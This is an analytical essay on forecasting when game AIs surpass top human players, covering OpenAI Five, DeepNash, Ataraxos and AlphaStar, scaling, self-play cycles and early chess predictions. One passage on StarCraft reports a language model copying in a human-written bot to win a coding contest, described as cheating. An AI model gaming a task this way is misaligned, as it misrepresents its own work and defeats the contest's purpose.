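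The two wins over OG, the reigning world champions, are weak evidence on their own, but they followed ten straight wins over other professional teams. Going from the single win over Team Secret to beating OG took eight months, while the equivalent step took five months in Go and eight and a half years in chess.

The list doesn't rate the opponents, so weaker opponents might partly explain the change between August and October. Game lengths are better evidence that the program itself had improved. In August it won every game that ended within 25 minutes and lost every longer one. Berner and colleagues explain that early versions concentrated on large group fights. The program won quickly if these went well, but could not recover once it fell behind. Later versions gathered resources and avoided fights when they were losing. In October, the program beat Team Lithium twice in games of about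 48 minutes, a length at which it had only lost before.

### What changed between August and April

OpenAI Five learned by self-play, playing about 80% of its games against its current version and 20% against older ones. It did no search. The training rewarded winning and also intermediate achievements such as earning gold and destroying buildings, because the program would have learned much more slowly from a reward that came only at the end of a 20,000-step game.

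The learning algorithm stayed the same from August 2018 to April 2019, while the amount of training grew. The run had made about 82,000 rounds of updates by mid-August and 220,000 by early April. Total computation grew by a larger factor, because each later round took more of it. On 26 August, three days after the loss at the year's biggest tournament, the team enlarged the network from 44 million adjustable values to 157 million.

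By the day of the OG match, the run had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of training compute. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 calculations a second for a day. The total covers only the processors that updated the network, which accounted for roughly 30% of the cost. Most of the rest went to playing the training games.

OpenAI kept this single run going for ten months while the game changed. Valve, the game's publisher, regularly releases new versions with different items, abilities and maps, and the OpenAI team was also adding parts of the game that it had left out at the start. The team altered the existing network so that it kept its skill, a process it called surgery, instead of starting again after each change as would have been usual. To widen a layer, for example, the engineers gave the new units random incoming connections and set their outgoing connections to zero. The larger network then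 played exactly as the smaller one had until further training brought the new units into use.

The team performed more than twenty of these operations. Training from scratch took about two months, so restarting every time would have lengthened the project from ten months to about forty. Eight days before the OG match, the team moved the program to the latest version of the game. Without surgery, the program could not have played on that version unless the match was delayed.

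More hardware shortened training, but less than proportionally. In small experiments, Berner and colleagues found that processing eight times as much data per update, which takes about eight times the hardware, brought the program to a given skill level about 2.5 times as fast. At that rate, doubling the hardware cuts training time by about a quarter. The experiments covered only early training, and the researchers suspected that extra hardware would help more later. Still, a forecaster who assumes that doubling the hardware halves the training time will probably be too optimistic.

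### The second run

After the match, the team trained a new program from scratch on the final version of the game, with the final settings. This run, called Rerun, lasted from May to July 2019 and used about 150 petaflop/s-days, a fifth of the computation in the original run. It won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five from the ten-month run, which corresponds to a lead of over 670 Elo points.

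Berner and colleagues report that the ten-month run had levelled off at a lower skill than the fresh run, Rerun, reached. Rerun was still improving when they stopped it, and they had not yet made the final adjustments to its settings. In April 2019 the method could still improve by at least 670 points, though anyone who watched only the original run could have concluded that it was near its limit. The plateau probably came from repeatedly altering one network. As in Jones's experiments with Hex, one flat training run was a poor guide to what the best run could reach.

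Rerun also suggests that 770 petaflop/s-days is at least five times the computation a developer would need to beat OG if it already had the right settings. OpenAI did not have them in 2018, and found them partly through the long run. Surpassing top professionals for the first time therefore takes more computation than doing it again, and published compute figures for first successes include some of the search for good settings.

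Even the team's own ratings were an imperfect measure of how fast the program improved. The team rated each version of the program in games against 83 reference programs, many of them earlier versions of the same program. All the games used the final version of Dota 2, which put programs trained on older versions of the game at a disadvantage and made the later gains look larger. The rating curve bends upwards at about 600 petaflop/s-days of training compute, and the researchers attribute part of the bend to a major game update and a new action, both introduced at about that point.

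### The terms of the Dota matches

OpenAI Five beat OG in a restricted version of the game. Dota 2 had 117 heroes at the time, and OpenAI Five could play with and against only 17 of them, far fewer than professionals prepare for. A drafted game uses ten different heroes, so the restriction left about one in five billion of the possible sets of ten. The matches also excluded items that let a player control several units at once.

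Some of the program's decisions followed hand-written rules, including which items to buy, in what order to improve heroes' abilities, and how to control the courier that delivers items. Berner and colleagues believe the program would eventually have played better if it had learned to make these decisions itself. Even so, its reliance on rules makes the result weaker evidence of how well the learning method handles the whole game.

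The program also received about 16,000 numbers directly from the game at every step, whereas people look at a screen and have to click to see some details. The researchers tried to include only information a human could find, but the program received all of it at once. Its reaction time averaged 217 milliseconds, compared with about 250 for people in laboratory tests, and the researchers think people are probably slower than that during a game.

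The match conditions also changed during the year. In the matches of 5 and 9 August, each team had several couriers, which made it easier to keep heroes supplied. The developers switched to the normal single courier on 18 August, only days before the program lost to Pain Gaming and the Chinese veterans. Some of its poor results that month may be because it had hardly trained with one courier. In some games the two sides drafted their heroes, in others the organizers fixed the line-ups in advance, and in two of the games against SG Esports both teams used the same heroes. A trend line through the match results would reflect these changes as well as improvements in play.

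From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five, which won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. People abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, but excluding those lowers its win rate only to 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games, so at least one team beat it more than once and may have found a repeatable weakness. These results apply to the restricted game and aren't evidence that OpenAI Five would have beaten OG with all 117 heroes.

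### Why Stratego was harder to search

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a ten-by-ten board. When two pieces fight, both players see what they are, and the higher-ranked piece usually captures the other. A player normally wins by capturing the opponent's flag.

A chess program can judge a move by the position it leads to. In Stratego, the value of a move also depends on what the opponent believes. A player might chase an enemy colonel with a weak scout, hoping the opponent will mistake it for the marshal, the highest-ranked piece. The bluff works only if the player sometimes chases with the real marshal and doesn't bluff too often. Good play therefore means choosing moves at random, with the right frequencies.

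Poker programs had already combined search with this kind of reasoning. They considered all the private hands a player might hold, and Texas hold'em has only 1,326 of them. Stratego has more than 10^33 possible arrangements of the pieces, too many to list. The computer scientist Gabriele Farina said the poker techniques "definitely could not scale in this setting" (Zewe, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, MIT News, 2026).

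### DeepNash: expert play without search

*Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a DeepMind system that learned Stratego entirely from self-play and does not use search. DeepNash does not explicitly estimate the opponent's hidden pieces, because the researchers thought such an estimate would be of little use early in a game, when a player knows almost nothing about them.

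In games with bluffing, each new version of a self-play program often learns to beat the last one without getting better overall. DeepMind changed the learning process so that it settled close to a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. The resulting program varied its starting arrangements, bluffed with weak pieces and sacrificed strong ones to locate the opponent's best pieces.

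DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against the best earlier Stratego programs. In April 2022, it won 42 of 50 games (84%) against people on the online platform Gravon and reached the site's all-time top three. DeepMind announced that Stratego "has now been mastered". Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who worked on the project, expected DeepNash to do very well at the human world championships.

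The Gravon ranking was weaker evidence than it appeared. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, point out that most strong players had left the site by then and that its final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses they could exploit repeatedly. Sokota and colleagues built a rival program and so had a reason to rate DeepNash low, but DeepNash's next results support their view. At the 2023 world championship, it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it, including Pim Niemeijer.

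DeepNash was therefore near the level of top tournament players but had not surpassed the best of them. A forecaster who accepted the 2022 announcement would have concluded that AI surpassed the best Stratego players about three years before it did.

### Ataraxos: better training, then search

According to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026), Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, played 20 games in July 2025 against Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and ranked first for more than 600 weeks. Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1, a score of 85%. Niemeijer knew that its strategy would stay fixed and had three weeks to look for weaknesses in it, which De Boer considered a large handicap for the program. In August 2025, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the world championship.

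The two programs differ enormously in cost. The estimates for DeepNash's training time rest on the recollection of one of its developers.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Training examples | 5–10 trillion | about 50 billion |
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for 2–3 months | 16 GPUs for a week, plus 4 GPUs for four days |
| Cost at 2025 prices | $3–4.5 million | under $8,000 |
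| Search during a game | none | 1,000 simulated continuations per move |
| Demonstration games at the world championship | 19–9 in 2023 | 38–2 in 2025 |

Some of the saving came from engineering, since the team wrote a Stratego simulator that runs on graphics processors and updates millions of positions a second. But Ataraxos also needed only about a thirtieth as many games, so it learned more from each one.

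Training starts with large learning steps and a strong penalty for straying from random moves, which keeps the program from cycling through the same strategies. The penalty and the steps then shrink together so the program can settle on precise bluffing frequencies. Reducing the penalty too slowly left the program weak. Reducing it too fast brought quick early gains, but then the program became predictable, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit. The team also trained only on moves that turned out much better or worse than expected, which made each round of training about 2.5 times as fast and improved the final result.

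Ataraxos has a second network, the *belief network*, which predicts the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces one at a time from everything a player has seen so far. The team could train it on positions from self-play, where the identity of every piece is known.

During a game, the program uses the belief network to search in four steps.

1. It draws a sample of possible arrangements of the opponent's pieces, with likely arrangements coming up more often.
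2. For each move it is considering, it plays on from those arrangements for up to 40 moves, using its own network for both sides.
3. It estimates how good the final positions are and averages the estimates for each move.
4. It raises the probability of the moves with the best averages, but not far from what its network originally preferred, and picks a move at random according to the new probabilities.

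The sampling limits the search to a manageable number of plausible arrangements out of the 10^33 possible ones. The whole process takes about 1.26 seconds per move on one graphics processor.

### How much the search added

Sokota and colleagues switched off parts of the search and measured the change in strength against other programs.

| Version of Ataraxos | Processor time per move | Elo rating |
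|---|---|---|
| Network alone, no search | 0.004 seconds | 2095 |
| Search that assumes the opponent moves at random | 1.07 seconds | 2148 |
| Short search with the belief network | 0.26 seconds | 2169 |
| Full search with the belief network | 1.26 seconds | 2218 |
| Full search, free to depart from the network's preferences | 1.26 seconds | 1733 |

The full search added 123 points. About 70 came from the belief network, although the two ratings' margins of error overlap slightly. The bottom row shows why earlier attempts to add search could easily have failed. When the program followed its search results without staying close to its original preferences, it was 485 points weaker than with the restrained search and far weaker than with no search. The researchers explain that the unrestrained search relied on quirks of its own network's play that other opponents don't share.

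Ataraxos would probably have beaten Niemeijer without search, however. Its score of 85% corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points. Subtracting the 123 points from search leaves about 180, an expected score of 74%. This assumes that points gained against other programs count fully against people, and Sokota and colleagues warn that Elo is a flawed measure in Stratego because random play compresses the margins. But even if search was worth twice as much against Niemeijer, the network alone would still have been slightly ahead.

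Barrage Stratego, a faster version with eight pieces on each side, provides a direct test of what search adds. The team had not finished training the belief network when the matches started, so the program first played without search. It beat Niemeijer, the top-ranked player at the time, by 26 wins to 21 with 3 draws, and beat the players ranked third and fourth by wider margins. With search, it beat Niemeijer by 31 to 14 with 5 draws, although he had just spent 50 games studying a very similar opponent. Judging by his results, search added about 90 points, and the program was already stronger than him without it.

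The same pattern appears in *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which one player competes against two. The team's network beat the previous best program without search, and adding search widened the lead. Better training therefore seems to account for most of the progress, though search helps. Search may matter more in other games with hidden information. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) credit new search methods for Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, a version of chess in which players see only part of the board.

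Extra computation during the game adds little strength in Stratego. The full search takes nearly five times as much processor time as the short one and adds 49 points, or about 20 per doubling, a tenth of what KataGo's network gained. The researchers say the gain is limited because their search imitates a single step of training. A developer 300 points behind the best Stratego player could not have caught up by using a more powerful computer during the match.

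### Whether more training could have been enough

Nobody trained DeepNash for longer, so it is uncertain whether it could have beaten Niemeijer with more training alone. Sokota and colleagues asked for a match between DeepNash and their own program, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works, so the two can't be compared directly now.

The demonstration games allow a rough comparison of DeepNash with Niemeijer. DeepNash's 19–9 record corresponds to a lead of about 130 Elo points over its opponents, and Ataraxos's 38–2 record to a lead of about 510. If the two groups of opponents were equally strong, Ataraxos was about 380 points better than DeepNash. It was about 300 points better than Niemeijer, so DeepNash would have been about 80 points behind him. The samples are so small that the true gap could easily be a few hundred points larger, or zero.

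At the rate Neumann and Gros measured in Connect Four, DeepNash would have gained 220 points from each tenfold increase in training compute. Closing an 80-point gap would then have taken about 2.3 times the compute, or $7–10 million at DeepNash's estimated cost, and closing a 300-point gap would have taken 23 times the compute, or $70–100 million. A large company could easily have afforded the smaller sum and might have paid the larger one.

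Training DeepNash for longer might also have barely improved its play. Sokota and colleagues found that their program levelled off late in training unless they reduced the size of its learning steps on a schedule. This may not apply to DeepNash, which used a different method, but it shows that training settings can cause a plateau in Stratego that extra computation would not fix.

Stratego may therefore not have required a new method, but a better method was the first to surpass the strongest human players. It did so at about a five-hundredth of DeepNash's cost, and by a much larger margin than DeepMind would probably have reached by doubling its budget.

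### Signs that were visible beforehand

When OpenAI Five lost its matches in late August 2018, its training run was less than two months old. Without any new discovery, the team could still enlarge the network, use more data per update and train for many more months, and it had the money to do all three. The program was already beating professionals in short games, and its losses had a common cause that more training might remove. With the team's internal ratings, a forecaster could have estimated how fast the program was improving and when it would surpass the best professionals, much as Berliner did for chess. Outsiders had only a handful of results from matches played under changing rules, and six weeks after the last of these losses the program beat a professional team 3–0.

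A similar calculation would not have been possible after DeepNash's defeats in 2023, because there was no series of improving versions to fit a line to. DeepMind had also already spent millions of dollars on training. The three years between DeepNash's Gravon games and the match with Niemeijer show how long it took someone to build a better program, but they are weak evidence of how quickly any program was improving.

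A forecaster could still have noticed that DeepNash, unlike the strongest programs for chess, Go and poker, did not search during a game, and that adding search was an obvious way to try to make a stronger program. That reasoning would have led to the right forecast, but partly for the wrong reason, because most of the gain came from training, where DeepNash had no obvious gap.

Research papers were a better sign than the large companies' budgets. Sokota and several co-authors published the training method behind Ataraxos in 2023 and its approach to search in 2024, both at least a year before the match with Niemeijer. Testing both methods on Stratego took 16 graphics processors for a week, which many university groups could have arranged.

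## Why progress can stop below the top

After DeepNash came close to the best Stratego players, it took three years for a program to beat them. The gap has been longer in the video game StarCraft II. DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals in December 2018 and ranked above 99.8% of European players the following year. DeepMind then declared the challenge complete. Seven years later, no program appears to have beaten the best players in a well-documented match on terms both sides accepted.

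In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and fight in real time until one has lost every building. Players see only what their own units can see. Each plays one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and need different strategies.

### AlphaStar's matches

| Date | Opponent | AlphaStar's wins–losses | How AlphaStar saw the game |
|---|---|---|---|
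| 12 December 2018 | Dario "TLO" Wünsch | 5–0 | whole map at once |
| 19 December 2018 | Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz | 5–0 | whole map at once |
| 24 January 2019 | MaNa | 0–1 | through a movable camera |
| Summer 2019 | players on the European ladder | 61–29 | through a movable camera |

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that the program first learned to imitate human games. Hundreds of versions then played one another for 14 days, and DeepMind chose a mixture of the best ones. Willie Jones reports in *DeepMind's AI Shows Itself to Be a World-Beating World Builder* that one opponent, TLO, was 42nd in the world at the end of 2018. TLO normally played Zerg, but AlphaStar had learned only Protoss against Protoss, so he had to play Protoss. MaNa, a stronger opponent, specialized in Protoss.

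DeepMind kept the results secret until 24 January 2019, when MaNa played one more game, live, against a new version. The earlier versions had received data on every visible unit on the map, whereas people see one screen at a time. The new version had to move a camera as people do, and MaNa beat it.

Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, considers three explanations for AlphaStar's loss to MaNa. The version that lost may have had trouble using the camera, since it seemed worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map. It had also trained for only seven days, and versions with that much training had lost 94% of their games to the ones that beat MaNa, a gap of about 480 Elo points. Or AlphaStar may have had an exploitable flaw all along, which MaNa found in his sixth game. In December he had faced a different version in every game, so he could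 not study any of them. Korzekwa thinks the first two explanations matter most, but one game is not enough to confirm this.

### The dispute over speed

StarCraft II professionals issue hundreds of commands a minute, and a player who controls each unit precisely can beat a larger army. DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, against 390 for the professional MaNa, and took 350 milliseconds to react. It concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions.

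Average action rates don't show when the actions happen. In the second game, MaNa peaked at 615 actions per minute over five seconds and AlphaStar at 495. MaNa's peak came early, when he was switching between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar's came in the battle that probably decided the game. Korzekwa also examined 15 replays of matches between professionals. They usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute in combat, and he found nobody who was clearly above 400 to 450. AlphaStar exceeded 400 for five seconds of combat 14 times, with no wasted clicks. In each of its wins over MaNa, it peaked at close to 500 or higher.

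Korzekwa concludes that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to affect the matches substantially. He judged by eye which moments counted as combat and says he is not an expert at the game, but DeepMind also added a note to its announcement saying that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either human player's. The December wins are therefore poor evidence of how AlphaStar would have done at human speed.

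### Grandmaster, and the players above it

For the next test, DeepMind agreed limits with professionals. AlphaStar had to use the camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. It played all three races, anonymously, against players who had agreed that they might face it. DeepMind trained twelve agents for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's TPU chips. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, Nature, October 2019) reported ratings of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg, all in Grandmaster, the highest league.

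These ratings are on the game's own scale, called MMR, which works differently from Elo. The expected score is approximately

E = Φ(lead / 568)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of 400 MMR points gives about 76%, the same as 200 Elo points, so one Elo point is worth about two MMR points. AlphaStar gained about 2,350 MMR points between the version that only imitated people and the final one, or very roughly 1,150 Elo points.

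AlphaStar was still well short of the strongest players. The European ladder had about 90,000 ranked players, so ranking above 99.8% of them left around 180 people ahead. DeepMind had also tuned the imitation network on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200, so some people were evidently rated higher than the Terran and Zerg versions. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reported that AlphaStar could not beat the world's best player. Dave Churchill, a researcher who works on StarCraft programs, told the magazine that AlphaStar was "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level" and was vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before.

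The one report of a win over a top player comes from a discussion on the StarCraft forum TL.net, to which franzji (2019) also contributed. A user there, linking to posts by TLO, wrote that AlphaStar had beaten Joona "Serral" Sotala, then one of the best players in the world, 4–1 around BlizzCon that November. Another user replied that Serral had been unable to use his own equipment or set his own shortcut keys. If both are right, the match was an exhibition on terms that a professional would not have chosen. A 4–1 score is weak evidence anyway, as it was when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by the same margin.

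Some later surveys overstate AlphaStar's results in StarCraft II. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) credits it with "mastering" the game, and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as dominating one-on-one competition. The evidence suggests that AlphaStar was near professional level and had not surpassed the best players.

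### What has happened since 2019

Later attempts that followed AlphaStar's approach were smaller. *TStarBot-X* (2020) trained a league of agents in the same way. By the last day of training, its main agent beat all the earlier agents except a few recent ones trained to find its weaknesses. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) used limited hardware and a single map, and its agents could compete with some of the opponents built into the game. Each training run still took several days, so the project ran few experiments and left self-play for later.

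Several groups have since used language models to play the game. They usually test these agents against the game's built-in opponent, which has ten difficulty levels (listed in *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy*, 2025). Level 7, called Elite, is the hardest at which the opponent doesn't cheat. DeepMind estimated that it plays about as well as a human in the gold league, far below professional level. An agent from 2024 won about 8% of its games at level 6, according to a comparison in *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025). *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) tested its agent at levels 5 and 6. In *JEV-Star* (2026), an agent that uses GPT-6 for planning won all four of its completed games against opponents that don't cheat, two of them at level 7.

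That is clear progress in two years, but DeepMind's imitation network beat the same level in 95% of games before AlphaStar had played against itself. The results are similar in the original StarCraft. In a fan-run contest in 2026, language models had an hour each to write a program that plays it. 24tv.ua's *GPT-6 Astra від OpenAI змусили грати у відеогру* reports that the bot written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could not get ahead of its rivals. The model then copied in Stardust, a strong bot that a human programmer released in 2020. Lane (2026) treats this as theft in *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft*. The organizer removed the copied code and let the model continue.

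### Three things that can stall

A *run* stalls when one network stops improving, even though a fresh or larger network trained the same way would overtake it. This happened with OpenAI Five. Outside observers see the program's results level off, but its developers can restart progress by training a new network.

A method stalls when new runs, larger networks and more computation all produce players of about the same strength. Observers would see several versions of a program, or programs from several teams, cluster below the champion. Progress then needs a new idea, and nobody can predict with much confidence when one will arrive.

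A *project* stalls when its developers stop working on it, which can happen while its results are still improving. AlphaStar is the best example. After 27 days of training it was in the top 0.5% of European players (about the top 450), and after 44 days it was in the top 0.15% (about the top 135). Some of that gain may be an artefact, because DeepMind had to cut the 27-day test short while the rating was still climbing, after players noticed three accounts that had all played exactly the same number of games. But nothing in the published results suggests that the run had levelled off. Nobody continued it, so it is unknown whether the method would have levelled off before reaching Serral's level.

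### Diminishing returns

More computation helps a program find and correct its mistakes. The program tends to correct common mistakes first, so later doublings of computation usually improve it less. The Go program MoGo gained about 390 Elo points from one doubling of its simulations and about 60 from the eighth doubling after that, so on average each doubling added about 79% as many points as the one before. If that had continued, all further doublings together would have added only about 230 points.

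In general, if the next doubling adds a points and each one after it adds r times as much as the last, the total gain from n doublings is

a × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

and it can never exceed a / (1 − r). The table compares a program that gains 100 points from every doubling with one whose gains start at 100 and shrink by a fifth each time.

| Gap to the champion | Compute needed, constant gains | Compute needed, shrinking gains |
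|---|---|---|
| 300 points | 8× | 17× |
| 450 points | 23× | about 1,300× |
| 550 points | 45× | no amount is enough |

The two programs look the same at the first doubling of compute, so a forecaster needs at least three versions with known compute to tell them apart. The difference matters far more when the champion is much stronger than the current program than when the gap is small. If several generations each use much more hardware but gain less than the last, even with larger networks, that suggests the method is nearing its limit. In Go, progress restarted when AlphaGo added a network that judges positions, so it no longer relied only on playing random moves to the end of the game.

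### Self-play that goes round in circles

Some strategies beat one another in a circle. In StarCraft II, Immortals beat Stalkers, Void Rays beat Immortals, and Stalkers beat Void Rays. Void Rays win against Immortals because they fly, and Immortals cannot shoot at flying units. Suppose a program relies on Stalkers and trains only against its latest copy. It learns to build Immortals, then Void Rays, then Stalkers again, because each beats the one before. If each version beats the previous one 70% of the time, Elo ratings based on those games rise by 147 points a step. After three steps the program seems to have gained 441 points, but it has returned to its original strategy.

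Vinyals and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Balduzzi and colleagues, *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, on this danger. The usual remedy, called fictitious self-play, is to train against all past versions, so that a program can't forget how to beat Stalkers while it is learning to beat Immortals. That wastes most of the games on opponents it already beats. AlphaStar therefore met past versions in proportion to

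(1 − x)ᵖ

where x is its chance of beating that version and p sets how strongly it concentrates on the hard ones. Say a program beats nine old versions 95% of the time and a tenth only 20% of the time. If it chose opponents evenly, it would spend 10% of its games on the one that beats it. With p = 2 it would spend about 97% of them there.

DeepMind also added *exploiters*, agents whose only job was to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole league. A second DeepMind post, also called *AlphaStar* (October 2019), compares them to a friend who exposes a player's flaws to help them improve, rather than trying to beat everyone else.

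In small-scale tests, agents trained by plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519, almost the same as the 1,540 of agents that also practised against past versions. But the self-play agents won an average of 46% of games against whichever of their own past versions was hardest to beat, compared with about 70% for agents with the mixed training. Adding both kinds of exploiter to the mixed training raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

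The remedy seems to have worked within the league, where the newest agents beat the older ones and showed little sign of forgetting. But it could only teach AlphaStar to handle strategies that some agent in the league had tried. Players on the ladder found others, and AlphaStar lost one game to an army of only flying units. The league also takes a lot of compute, since twelve agents must train to produce three that play.

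If a program is cycling through strategies, outsiders would see each version beat the last without doing better against people, or see a new version lose to an old trick that an earlier one could handle. Progress restarts when the developers widen the range of opponents by adding stored versions of the program, programs trained to exploit its weaknesses, or games against people.

### Opponents who study the machine

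A program's strength usually stays fixed between versions, while its opponents keep learning. Hitech's results flattened after 1986 partly because players had collected its games. The Deep Blue team allowed 200 rating points for Kasparov's preparation, which would cut the program's expected score against an otherwise equal champion from 50% to 24%.

AlphaStar earned its Grandmaster rating against opponents who did not know which account was AlphaStar, and Vinyals and colleagues state that the test did not measure how easily people could exploit it over repeated games. Korzekwa looked at replays from players who thought they had faced it. In these games, the suspected AlphaStar accounts blocked themselves into their own base with buildings, crowded their units into narrow passages and kept to a failing plan. Opponents who knew they were facing AlphaStar could have planned for those habits.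 MaNa said of the final version that, as a professional, he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

Studying a program's play isn't always enough to beat it. Straka and colleagues report that the Generals.io program stayed first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped with its time on the ladder, although regular opponents had more than two months to learn its habits. Shin Jin-seo studied KataGo for months before their series and still needed two extra stones. He did find something he could use, telling The Korea Times that the program is "too perfect" and doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. Preparation adds a limited amount to a player's strength, so it can hold off a program that is level with the champion but not one that is far ahead.

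A program with this problem does well when it first plays people and worse when it plays the same people again. Retraining it regularly, ideally on the games it lost, can restore its lead. Using several different versions of the program can also help, as DeepMind did in its December matches.

### A part of the game that the method cannot learn

More training does not help a program learn a strategy it never tries. In StarCraft II, a program that has learned to fight with ground units does worse at first if it starts building flying ones, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. Training then makes it less likely to build them, until it stops. To find a good air strategy by chance, it would have to choose a precise sequence of moves over thousands of steps.

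AlphaStar avoided the problem by learning from 971,000 human games. Later in training, DeepMind rewarded it for following strategies taken from those games and penalized it for drifting too far from human play. In small-scale tests, agents trained with the human games, rewards and penalties reached a rating of 1,540, while agents that learned from self-play alone reached 149. A network trained only to imitate people reached 936. A team without the human games might have concluded that self-play fails at StarCraft II, when its agents lacked a source of strategies to practise.

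Bridge has a different form of the same problem. Two pairs of partners first bid for the right to choose the trump suit, and then they play the cards. The bids also serve as a code that partners use to describe their hidden cards. A program could learn to play the cards better than any champion and still be unable to enter an ordinary tournament because it can't bid. Learning to bid by training against copies of itself is awkward, because the copies may develop a code that no human partner understands, and tournament rules entitle opponents to an explanation of what the bids mean. A win over champions in card play alone is therefore weak evidence of when a program will win at the whole game.

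A program can stall below the top professionals because it can't handle one part of the game. Match terms often leave that part out. Otherwise the gap appears as uneven play, with the program excellent in some phases and poor in one, and extra hardware improves only the phases it was already good at. New data or a new component can close the gap quickly, as a better training method did in Stratego, but when that happens depends on someone having the idea.

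### Games that change

The rules of chess and Go hardly change, but video game publishers alter their games several times a year. A few weeks before AlphaStar's ladder test, Blizzard, which makes StarCraft II, replaced some of the maps in use. DeepMind didn't retrain AlphaStar, and entered it only on the four maps it had trained on that were still in the pool of seven. That was enough for a test held over one summer, but the game kept changing. AlphaStar played on version 4.9.3, and by 2025 researchers were testing their agents on version 5.0.14. A professional who faced the 2019 program in 2026 would be playing a different version of the game from the one it had learned.

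Game updates create extra work for a team that is still training its program. OpenAI, for example, repeatedly modified its Dota 2 network so that training could continue, a process it called "surgery". If a team has stopped training, its program gets weaker at the current game with every update. An outsider would see the program play only on old versions or selected maps, or see its results dip after each update. Further training on the current version is enough to restore the program's strength, so updates delay the point at which AI surpasses the strongest professionals but don't prevent it.

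### Sponsors who stop

When the Nature paper appeared, DeepMind considered that it had met its goal of reaching the top league under fair conditions, and David Silver, one of the project's leaders, indicated that the team might rest. Beating the world champion would have cost more and, after its success at Go, might have brought DeepMind less attention. OpenAI likewise stopped training its second Dota 2 program while it was still improving.

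Other teams could not easily take over, because AlphaStar's final training used 384 TPUs for 44 days, along with thousands of ordinary processors to run the games. That was about six times as much TPU time per agent as for the version that beat MaNa in December. The 2021 project, which trained for several days on limited hardware, could compete only with built-in opponents. Such a stall ends when another sponsor wants the result, or when the cost falls far enough for a university group to do the work. Falling costs ended the stall in Stratego, with Ataraxos.

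### Signs of a short wait or a long one

An outsider can check five things about a program that is near professional level.

| Sign | Points to a crossing soon | Points to a long plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Recent gains against fixed opponents | steady over the last few versions | shrinking, or visible only against its own latest copies |
| Response to more compute | each doubling still adds about as much | each doubling adds less, even with larger networks |
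| Compute still unspent | developers could afford ten times more | the last run was the largest they could manage |
| Kind of games lost | varied, or with a cause that training is already reducing | the same trick works again, or one phase of the game always fails |
| Money | a team is training now and wants the match | the sponsor has declared success or moved on |

Measuring progress requires opponents that stay the same, because circular self-play and improving humans can distort other comparisons. Old versions of other programs work well. Measuring progress also takes more games than most developers publish. Near an even score, the uncertainty in a rating is about 350 / √n Elo points after n games, so distinguishing a 50-point gain from no gain takes roughly 400 games with each version. A change from two wins in five games to three in five is very weak evidence of improvement.

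Some of these signs matter more than others. Unspent compute matters only if the program responds to it, so a forecaster should multiply the number of doublings still available by the rating points gained per doubling. A developer who can afford ten times the compute (3.3 doublings) can expect about 330 points at 100 points per doubling, but only about 70 at 20 per doubling. Losses to a repeated trick are ambiguous at first, because exploiters or a few weeks of training might remove the weakness, but they are a bad sign if the weakness survives two or three new versions. A lack of money can override every other sign in the table, because a program that nobody is training will not improve, however promising its curve was.

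OpenAI Five showed most of the good signs even after its defeats in August 2018. The signs for AlphaStar in November 2019 were mixed. It had risen from the top 0.5% to the top 0.15% in its last 17 days of training, and Google could have afforded a far longer run. Its losses were less encouraging, because the suspected AlphaStar accounts kept making the kind of mistake that had lost it the game in January. The worst sign was DeepMind's decision to call the challenge complete, which was public on the day the results came out.

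## What people predicted and how it turned out

It is easier to see in 2026 why AlphaStar fell short of the strongest professionals than it was to predict it in 2019, so forecasts made before the result was known are a better guide to how well anyone can predict when AI will surpass the best human players. People have predicted dates for computer victories at chess and Go since the 1950s and at StarCraft since at least 2016, and most of those dates have now passed.

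### Chess

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made the best-known prediction. In 1957 they told a meeting of operations researchers that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it. Simon (1998) later confirmed this in an email. Their reasons, quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), were that one computer designed small electric motors, another composed music, another played "a pretty fair game of checkers", several knew the rudiments of chess, and research was moving fast. None of this measured how far chess programs were from the champion's level. Ten years later, the best program was still slightly weaker than the average tournament player.

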